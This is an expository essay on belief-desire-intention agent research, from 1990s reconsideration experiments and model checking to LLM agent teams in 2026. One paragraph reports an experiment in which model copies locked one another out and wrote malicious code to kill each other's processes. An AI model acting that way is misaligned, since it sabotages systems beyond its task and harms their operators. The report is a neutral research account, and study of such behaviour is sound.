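How often an agent should reconsider is partly an empirical question. David Kinny and Georgeff studied it in 1991 with a simplified Tileworld, a simulated grid where holes appear and disappear and an agent scores points by reaching them in time. They compared bold agents, which never reconsider before finishing a plan, with cautious agents, which reconsider after every action. Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because cautious ones wasted time deliberating. Cautious agents tended to do better when the world changed fast, because they noticed when a target had gone or a better one had appeared.

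Schut and Wooldridge ran similar experiments in 2001 and added an adaptive agent, which decides for itself when to reconsider. Their grid was 20 squares wide. A new hole appeared every 60 to 240 time steps and lasted 240 to 960 steps. They varied the world's rate of change relative to the agent's speed from 1 to 80, and planning time from 0 to 4 steps. Each run lasted 15,000 steps, with 25 trials. They measured effectiveness as the agent's score divided by the highest score it could have achieved.

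The adaptive agent uses an idea from Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald, who treated deliberation as one more action, worth doing when its expected benefit exceeds the cost of the time it takes. In the Tileworld this becomes a simple rule: keep going while

*distance to the target hole < average distance to a square ÷ estimated number of new holes since the last deliberation.*

If the average distance is 10 squares and the target is 4 squares away, the agent keeps going when it expects two new holes (10 ÷ 2 = 5, more than 4) and reconsiders when it expects three (10 ÷ 3 ≈ 3.3, less than 4). It knows only how often holes tend to appear, not when or where.

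When planning took no time, the bold agent beat the cautious one up to a rate of change of about 28, and the cautious one did better beyond that. The adaptive agent beat both at every rate. The bold agent's lead at lower rates is odd, since replanning took the cautious agent no time. Presumably the cautious agent lost time by changing direction whenever a nearer hole appeared, which would mean that commitment can help even when planning takes no time.

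When planning took 4 steps, the cautious agent's effectiveness fell the most, because it made a new plan after every move. The adaptive agent was then only about as effective as the bold one, though it made far fewer moves. Schut and Wooldridge conclude that the adaptive agent was still better, but this depends on treating fewer moves as an advantage. They also found that it became less committed as planning got slower, because more can change in the world during a long planning period, so a plan goes out of date sooner.

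The rule works because the Tileworld is so simple, and because Schut and Wooldridge gave the agent the statistics of how holes appear, which they hoped later agents would learn for themselves. The philosopher Fabrizio Cariani judged in 2024 that the existing proposals for when to reconsider, if they were detailed enough to use, were either too specific to one task or too demanding to compute. *Revising Beliefs and Intentions in Stochastic Environments* (2024) reports that researchers have worked much less on revising intentions than on revising beliefs. It describes a logic for revising both together, interpreted on Markov decision processes, which give the probability of each outcome of each action.

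### BDI programs in use

OASIS was probably the most ambitious early application. It had one agent for each arriving aircraft, plus others that modelled the wind, ordered the landings and checked trajectories, so seventy or eighty agents could be running at once. In 1995 it was being tested at Sydney airport, where it received live radar data and ran alongside the existing system.

Rao and Georgeff also list space shuttle diagnosis, telecommunications networks and air-combat simulation among the uses of PRS and its successor, dMARS. Wooldridge and Jennings, in their survey, describe the shuttle work as an evaluation of PRS on simulated maintenance procedures. The developers of the air-combat simulation had modelled pilots' reasoning with FORTRAN rules. When they replaced these with plans, the time needed to change a tactic fell from two months to less than a day. This is good evidence that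 plans are easier to write and modify than FORTRAN rules, but not that the agents chose better tactics.

Jennings's GRATE* provides a more direct test of whether intentions improve behaviour. Each GRATE* agent has one layer that solves problems in its domain and another that coordinates with other agents, using both joint and individual intentions. Jennings tested a group of these agents on managing electricity transport and compared them with agents that had only individual intentions and with selfish agents. Wooldridge and Jennings report that GRATE* did significantly better when the situation became complex and dynamic. Joint commitment therefore helped in a realistic industrial problem, although GRATE* did not have to satisfy any formula of a BDI logic.

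### Which worlds does a program have?

To say that a program satisfies a formula such as (Bel i Open(valve32)), we need to know which possible worlds fit the program's beliefs. Wooldridge stressed that the logic doesn't specify them. A designer can choose an accessibility relation with the right mathematical properties, but the program's code doesn't determine which one is correct.

Two reasonable definitions of a program's belief worlds can give opposite results for the same program at the same moment. Just before the household robot opens the fridge, its memory contains the fact that there is beer inside, but the fridge is empty. If its belief worlds are those in which every fact in its memory is true, there is beer in the fridge in all of them, so the robot believes there is beer. If its belief worlds are those it can't tell apart from the real one (a standard way to define knowledge),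 they include the real world with its empty fridge, so the robot doesn't believe there is beer. Intentions are even harder to define from a program's state. Whether Janine intends the pain depends on whether a painless extraction is among her intention worlds, and we can't determine that from a stack with "have tooth extracted" on it.

This affects all three things people hoped to do with the logic. The first is to specify a system. A designer can write that agent i should intend agent j to believe the valve is open, but the programmer who receives this specification has no definite way to tell which programs satisfy it.

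The second use is to generate a program from the specification automatically. Michael Fisher's Concurrent MetateM executes specifications in temporal logic directly. Rao and Georgeff object that this is too slow when the environment changes about as fast as the system can compute. Stanley Rosenschein and Leslie Kaelbling instead compiled a specification into a digital circuit, so that all the logical reasoning took place before the machine started running. They could do so because they defined knowledge in terms of the machine's states. A machine in a given state knows φ if φ is true whenever the machine is in that state. Desires and intentions have no equally obvious definition.

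Verification, the third use, means checking that a finished program meets its specification. One way is to prove it, but that requires describing the program in the logic, which raises the same question about worlds. The alternative is model checking, which Rao and Georgeff proposed for BDI logics in 1993. Given a finite model, this method is fast, at least for propositional logics with a restricted language for time. To check (Int i (Bel j Open(valve32))), the checker marks every state in which the valve is open. It then marks each state whose belief arrows for j all lead to marked states, and then each state whose intention arrows for i all lead to states with the second mark. Operators such as E◇ work similarly, by tracing backwards along the arrows of time. With 1,000 states there are at most a million arrows of each kind, so each operator takes at most about a million steps. The total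 work grows in proportion to the length of the formula and the size of the model, so the problem takes polynomial time. Deciding whether a formula is true in *some* model is generally much harder, because the checker must also find the model.

A program determines only part of the logic's model. Running each instruction shows which state comes next, which gives us the arrows for time, but no instruction generates the arrows for belief, desire or intention.

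Rao and Georgeff partly answered this by turning their comparison with decision trees into a procedure. They start with a tree that includes probabilities and payoffs, and split it at its chance nodes to get the belief worlds. The payoffs determine the desire worlds, and the intention worlds keep only the best courses of action. An OASIS aircraft agent has one belief world for each possible wind velocity, with branches for the trajectories the aircraft could fly. In the desired branches the aircraft arrives at the right time, and in the intended ones it does so with, for example, the least fuel. The procedure yields definite relations, but it derives them from the designer's analysis of the problem. The program itself stored only current facts, and its plans included only the most fuel-efficient trajectories.

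The slides instead match axioms with steps of the control loop. For example, the function that generates options should not produce anything the agent believes impossible. Such rules are useful advice to programmers, but they don't show that a given program follows them. One axiom, which requires an agent to eventually act on each intention or drop it, fails for a blindly committed agent with an impossible goal.

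### Tying the logic to programs

In *Computationally Grounded Theories of Agency* (2000), Wooldridge required a theory of agency to be computationally grounded, meaning that we can interpret it in terms of some concrete model of computation. He held that we can claim a theory expresses properties of real systems only if it meets this requirement.

VSK logic, which Wooldridge helped to develop, meets this requirement. It describes an agent as a simple machine in an environment, and distinguishes what is true of the environment, what is visible to the agent, what the agent perceives and what it knows. A beer behind a closed fridge door is not visible to the robot. A beer on a distant shelf may be visible, but the robot won't perceive it if its camera is too poor. Each operator corresponds to part of the machine, so an axiom that the agent perceives everything visible describes its sensors.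 Unlike LORA, VSK also has a complete set of axioms for the machines it describes. But it doesn't represent desires or intentions. It also represents knowledge, which has to be true, so it can't describe the robot's mistaken belief about the fridge.

Su and colleagues (2005), in *Observation-Based Model for BDI-Agents*, grounded all three attitudes by associating the model of an agent with a computer program and interpreting statements about its beliefs, desires and intentions as properties of the program's computations. They also provide a complete proof system. The approach still uses possible worlds, in the form of computations, and logical omniscience remains. Someone must also still decide which computations count as desired or intended by the agent.

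Rao's programming language AgentSpeak(L), a simplified formal version of PRS, made it possible to give up the worlds altogether. In AgentSpeak, the robot's first plan might look like this:

`+!bring(beer) : in(beer, fridge) <- !at(fridge); open(fridge); take(beer); !at(owner).`

The part before the colon is the triggering event, here a new goal of bringing beer. The part between the colon and the arrow is the precondition, and the rest is the body, where an exclamation mark indicates a subgoal. An agent believes the facts in its belief base and intends the goals that the plans on its intention stacks are meant to achieve. Anyone can check both by inspecting the running program. Jason, an interpreter by Rafael Bordini and Jomi Hübner, runs an extended version of the language.

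These definitions solve the side-effect problem. If "have tooth extracted" is on Janine's stack and "suffer pain" isn't, she intends only the extraction. The definitions also avoid logical omniscience, but only by dropping nearly all the logical connections between attitudes. An agent that believes φ, and believes that φ implies ψ, won't believe ψ unless its programmer has arranged for it to draw that conclusion. We can use the definitions to work out what an agent believes and intends, but very little about what a rational agent ought to believe and intend, which was a large part of LORA's purpose.

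AgentSpeak programs can be verified by model checking. In *Verifying Multi-Agent Programs by Model Checking* (2006), Wooldridge and colleagues including Bordini and Fisher translate them automatically into Promela, the input language of the Spin model checker, or into Java, for the Java PathFinder model checker. The checker explores the states the program can reach and reads beliefs and intentions from the program's own data, so nobody has to supply accessibility relations for them.

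Designers have to write their requirements in a simplified BDI language, and the Promela translation also needs a restricted version of AgentSpeak that guarantees a finite number of states. Even a finite number can be too large, since twenty yes-or-no facts allow more than a million combinations. Bordini and others therefore worked on removing the parts of a program that don't affect the property being checked. In *Automated verification of multi-agent programs*, Muller, Fisher and colleagues later extended Java PathFinder to handle several agent languages. Their requirements combine temporal logic with "shallow" operators for an agent's attitudes, which refer to the program's stored data rather than to possible worlds.

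The programmer must also give the checker a model of the environment, and the result holds only for that environment. One might prove that whenever the household robot intends to bring a beer, it eventually either brings one or finds both the fridge and the cellar empty. The proof could be correct for a simulated house in which doors always open, and the robot could still get stuck behind a jammed cellar door.

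## Where the tradition stands now that agents are built on language models

Most new agents run on large language models (LLMs), which are trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. A control program sends the model a description of the situation, and the model outputs an action, such as a web search or a command. The control program then executes the action and returns the result to the model. This is roughly the loop in Wooldridge's book, except that one learned model replaces the separate functions for updating beliefs, generating options and planning.

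### The 1995 scenes today

LLM assistants now routinely sort email, point out relevant articles and look up travel, and some will also buy the ticket. Joanna Bryson, a professor of ethics and technology in Berlin, finds this alarming. In her abstract in *Keynote Speakers*, for the 2026 edition of AAMAS, a leading conference on multi-agent systems, she complains that users "blithely give password and credit card control" to systems that nobody has validated.

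The assistant imagined in 1995 obtained a technical report by communicating with other assistants. This is still uncommon, and a present-day assistant usually just downloads the report. The Ruritanian scene has not happened yet, since human controllers still direct air traffic and decide what to do when a neighbour's system fails.

Learned models, not symbolic methods, made these assistants possible. Wooldridge and Jennings had expected symbolic methods to stay dominant, but their forecast covered only the near future and was fair for the 1990s. Assistants still use symbolic software. When one compares flights, an ordinary database supplies the fares, and the model interprets the user's request and writes the database query.

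### What happened to the two obstacles

To deal with the transduction problem, the programmer of a PRS robot has to decide in advance that the robot should record where the beer is, and then write code that turns a camera image into `in(beer, fridge)`. An LLM that accepts images converts them, like words, into lists of numbers, and training determines what the numbers represent, so nobody has to choose the vocabulary. But this sidesteps the problem rather than solving it, because it produces no symbolic description that anyone could check for accuracy.

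LLMs pick up much of the common sense that researchers had struggled to write down as rules, because people's writing is full of it. They reason largely by generating text before they answer. That takes time, so in a fast-changing world an LLM agent, like the old planners, can arrive at an answer that was right when it started reasoning but no longer is.

Theorem proving was unworkable as a way for agents to decide what to do, but checking a finished proof is much easier than finding one, because a program only has to confirm that each step follows by a rule. In the mathematical work of 2026, an LLM proposes a proof, and the programming language Lean checks every step and accepts or rejects the proof.

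A logically omniscient agent that knew Peano's axioms would already know Fermat's Last Theorem, but real agents have to find a proof. Martin (2026) reports in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* that dozens of agents running Anthropic's model Claude needed 11 days and roughly 6 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of output to produce the first complete computer-checked proof. The agents also started from far more than Peano's axioms.

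### Wooldridge's current view

In his 2026 AAMAS keynote, *Rethinking Multi-agent Systems in the Era of LLMs*, Wooldridge said that LLMs have given "new life to our old dream". The dream was a team of experts, each with different knowledge, who together solve a problem none of them could solve alone. His example is DeepMind's co-Scientist, which he thinks has exactly the structure researchers envisaged decades ago. In an earlier talk with the same title, given in Singapore in January, he presented LLM agents as a continuation of earlier research on cooperation and discussed how errors and misunderstandings can spread when agents depend on one another's outputs, according to NTU's *Rethinking Multi-Agent Systems in the Era of Large Language Models*.

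He also co-wrote a much more critical paper, *Large Language Models Miss the Multi-Agent Mark* (La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues, 2025). The paper argues that many systems with several LLMs are called "multi-agent systems" without the substance. It concedes that LLM agents have two of the four properties in the weak notion of agency. They are reactive, because they adapt to changes in their input, and proactive, because they can split a task into parts and carry them out. Proactiveness is the more significant concession, because it ruled out ordinary software that merely responds to events.

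On social ability, La Malfa and colleagues complain that developers train each LLM alone, to answer users, and then assign it a role in a team through a prompt. If all the agents pursue a single objective such as accuracy, the team often amounts to a majority vote. They cite a survey in which 37% of the failures in LLM teams came from misalignment between agents or poor coordination, though this figure doesn't show how often teams fail. They want developers to include cooperation and competition in a model's initial training.

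La Malfa and colleagues also criticise the environments in which researchers put LLM agents. They classified the environments in about 110 papers on benchmarks and evaluations, published between 2023 and 2025, by how much an agent can observe, how predictable events are, whether each state depends on earlier ones, whether change is discrete or continuous, and how far agents can modify things. Most environments were partially observable, deterministic, dynamic and discrete, and the vast majority consisted of text. They object that such environments suit LLMs but no other kind of agent. They add that an LLM can give different answers to the same input even with its randomness set to zero, so a system that includes one can't be fully deterministic. In Camel, a well-known framework, pairs of LLMs sometimes swapped roles or exchanged messages endlessly.

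The sample came from a single category of a public reading list. It is good evidence of how researchers were testing LLM teams, but weaker evidence about the systems companies deploy.

La Malfa and colleagues found that most LLM agents take turns or run side by side, whereas agents in the older systems act at their own pace and have to handle messages that arrive at inconvenient times. Their search found only 22 works that explicitly modelled or discussed this, while one list of papers on LLM agents has more than 1,400 entries. They also think free text is a poor medium for routine messages, because the hearer has to guess whether "A car is coming", for example, is a remark or a warning. Older message languages such as KQML label each message with its purpose, much as LORA distinguishes informing from requesting.

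Finally, they looked at more than 60 papers that mention emergent behaviour, meaning behaviour that a group shows but its members don't show alone. Only a few defined a clear way to measure it. The rest mostly described whatever the researchers found striking.

La Malfa and colleagues recommend a division of labour rather than a return to agents that reason in logic. The LLM would extract the task from vague or incomplete instructions, and a formal planner would produce a plan guaranteed to achieve it. In 1995, by contrast, the question for Wooldridge was how to get a symbolic system to understand its surroundings at all.

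### Can models tell what others believe?

The criticism that LLMs lack social ability is based partly on tests of models from 2023 and 2024. In the classic test, the false-belief task, Maxi puts his chocolate in a cupboard and leaves, and somebody moves it while he is away. A child who understands that Maxi's belief is out of date says he will look in the cupboard when he comes back.

*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reviews the early results. For a study by Michal Kosinski, a research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis wrote forty new false-belief tasks, and GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-olds do. Tomer Ullman then showed that small changes to such tasks could make models fail. In one task, someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and so believes that it contains chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent, which removes the false belief, but GPT-3.5 often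 failed to account for the change. Later work traced many of these errors to a poor grasp of the physical world rather than of beliefs, since models trained only on text have no visual experience.

More recent models do better, and researchers have started to study how. In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) studied mainly Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a fairly small model. They traced its answers to particular attention heads, which are components that carry information from one part of the text to another. One group of heads tracks whether a representation differs from the current state of the world, and another retrieves the word for the answer. In LORA's terms, the first group detects that the real world is not among Maxi's belief worlds. The mechanism isn't specific to beliefs, and an out-of-date photograph poses the same kind of problem. Sahin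 and colleagues leave open whether the model also has a mechanism specifically for beliefs.

A correct answer about Maxi is weak evidence in any case. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the story and its answer are all over the internet, so most models have probably trained on them. A more useful question is whether agents can act on the difference between what they know and what others know.

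Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes such a test. Four agents had to choose between two options, for instance in hiring. The facts they all shared favoured the wrong option, but each agent also had private facts which together favoured the right one. Groups running Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time. Groups running the other models did so only 17% to 36% of the time, although a single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. Agents running most of these models could therefore weigh the evidence, but they didn't communicate it effectively or didn't believe one another. La Malfa and colleagues were right about most of the models in this test, but the Mythos 5 result makes it hard to argue that LLMs are inherently unable to do this.

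### Very large teams

In September 2026, OpenAI published a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can "blow up". Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) calls the result massive but controversial. The controversy is over credit. About 10,000 agents worked on the proof. They took about 88 hours, sent 2.7 million messages and produced roughly 130 billion tokens, according to company figures quoted in Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). Separate groups of agents tried different approaches. People did part of the coordinating, since OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) says staff used the company's coding tool to combine the groups' insights and write new prompts for them.

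The organisation of the Fermat work is clearer. Early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project. The team then adopted Prove2Me, a platform that links each statement to the smaller statements needed to prove it, so any agent can see which ones are ready to work on. DAPLab (2026), the Columbia University laboratory behind the platform, counts 29,500 intermediate theorems in the finished proof. Anthropic says that people occasionally commented on priorities or offered encouragement, but wrote no mathematics beyond the one-line statement of the theorem.

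Martin and four colleagues repeated the proof in November without Prove2Me. They used one lead agent and 999 helpers, each in its own sandbox with no internet access. The agents claimed tasks, shared notes and logged finished work in an ordinary SQL database. They finished in 28.7 hours, using a third as many output tokens and producing a proof one-seventh as long. These gains can't all be credited to the new organisation, because the agents also ran a newer model and began with a list of 60 statements to prove, a one-sentence sketch of the route and 47 lemmas from the September proof.

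The helpers mostly did not cooperate in the sense of Wooldridge and Jennings's four-stage model. The researchers chose both the goal and the team, so no agent had to recruit the others or negotiate a plan with them. Their prompt told the lead to divide up the work and the helpers to expect assignments. By the old slogan that objects do it for free, the helpers were objects, although each had to find its own way to prove its statement.

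The last stage, team action, fits much better. A member that learns the goal has been achieved has to make sure the whole group knows, and a database makes this easy. Any agent can read an entry and assume that the others can too, which is about as close to mutual belief as a real system is likely to get. The system also meets some of La Malfa and colleagues' demands. The database handled simultaneous entries from a thousand agents, the tools weren't designed specifically for LLMs, and Lean provided an objective measure of success.

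The lack of negotiation doesn't seem to have affected performance. A proof divides into pieces, a computer can check when each piece is done, and no helper had an interest that conflicted with another's. There is little direct evidence on whether a hierarchy is better than self-organisation. Anthropic had groups of agents build a fantasy game in 12 hours, and tried telling them to form teams, prescribing the teams, or appointing one agent as chief executive. The prompts made little difference, but all the games were bad, so the task may have been too hard to reveal a difference.

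Anthropic compared teamwork with independent work by having 45 agents with a shared forum look for security flaws in 15 software projects, while other agents searched assigned parts of the code on their own. The group running Claude Mythos Preview found 266 flaws with 27 million tokens, and the independent agents found 21 with 6.5 million. About half of the group's finds lay outside the core code that the independent agents were assigned. Within the core code, both used about the same number of tokens per flaw. Only 12 flaws turned up in both searches, so the group's main advantage was that it looked in different places. For many other tasks one agent is enough, and Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* says that developers often use several where one would do better.

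Negotiation matters more when agents have different masters. In another of Anthropic's experiments, three copies of a model each had to translate the same program into a different language, and none knew at first that the others existed. They assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose, and began to lock them out and write malicious code that killed the others' processes. With Mythos 5, 98% of the runs ended in a truce. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most ended by force or never settled. Cohen and Levesque's example of the robot Willie poses the same problem of how to get an agent that is committed to its instruction to see when it should stop.

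### What to keep

Some researchers mainly want builders of LLM agents to use the existing vocabulary. Vicente Botti, in *Agentic AI and Multiagentic* (2025), argues that "agentic AI" is a fashionable name for what the field has long called intelligent agents and multi-agent systems, and that people who don't know the older work will reinvent it. He is largely right about the terminology, since the weak definition of an agent from 1995 covers a modern coding agent unchanged. But LLM agents share the older field's problems and ways of organising a system much more than its methods for deciding what to do, which never worked across such a wide range of tasks.

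In *Agentifying Agentic AI* (2025), Virginia and Frank Dignum make the stronger claim that LLM agents need explicit models of reasoning, cooperation and governance, including BDI architectures, if people are to understand them and hold them accountable. A supervisor can inspect an explicit intention, and a program can enforce a rule about when to drop it. Their argument is conceptual, and they don't report an experiment that tests it.

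Others keep the BDI agent and put learned components inside it. *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (2025) surveys this work and finds it fragmented, with many researchers placing learned models in generic agent programs that make little use of BDI structure. NatBDI, which Ichida, Meneguzzi and Cardoso describe in *BDI Agents in Natural Language Environments* (2024), does use that structure. It combines plans that a developer writes in plain English with behaviour learned by trial and error. They tested it in ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation of school science tasks, and found that the plans made the agent more efficient than learning alone. This is evidence for BDI plans, but they compared NatBDI with a reinforcement learner, not with anything like the models of 2026.

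The opposing view is that explicit mental states are no longer needed. The best evidence for it is that the most capable agents don't have a BDI interpreter. No one wrote a plan library for the Fermat helpers, and an LLM controlling the household robot would probably suggest the shop across the road immediately.

Yet the Fermat agents needed some of what BDI theory describes. They lost track of their work until they had an external record of what remained to be done and who was doing it. A claimed task in a database is a little like an intention on an AgentSpeak stack, since anyone can look it up. The control program also sent the lead 19 automatic reminders of the time left, each encouraging it to keep going, as a crude substitute for the inertia of intentions.

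The resemblance does not extend to guarantees about what an agent will do. An AgentSpeak interpreter executes the plans on its stack, so a model checker can work out what the agent may do next. A row in a database only records what an LLM agent has claimed, and the model may do something else. Martin's team therefore used one program to check every command and file edit before it ran, and another to review the actions afterwards. The thousand-agent run could not show whether explicit intentions would make such agents safer or more reliable, because it did not compare the same model on the same long task with and without a program that enforces them.
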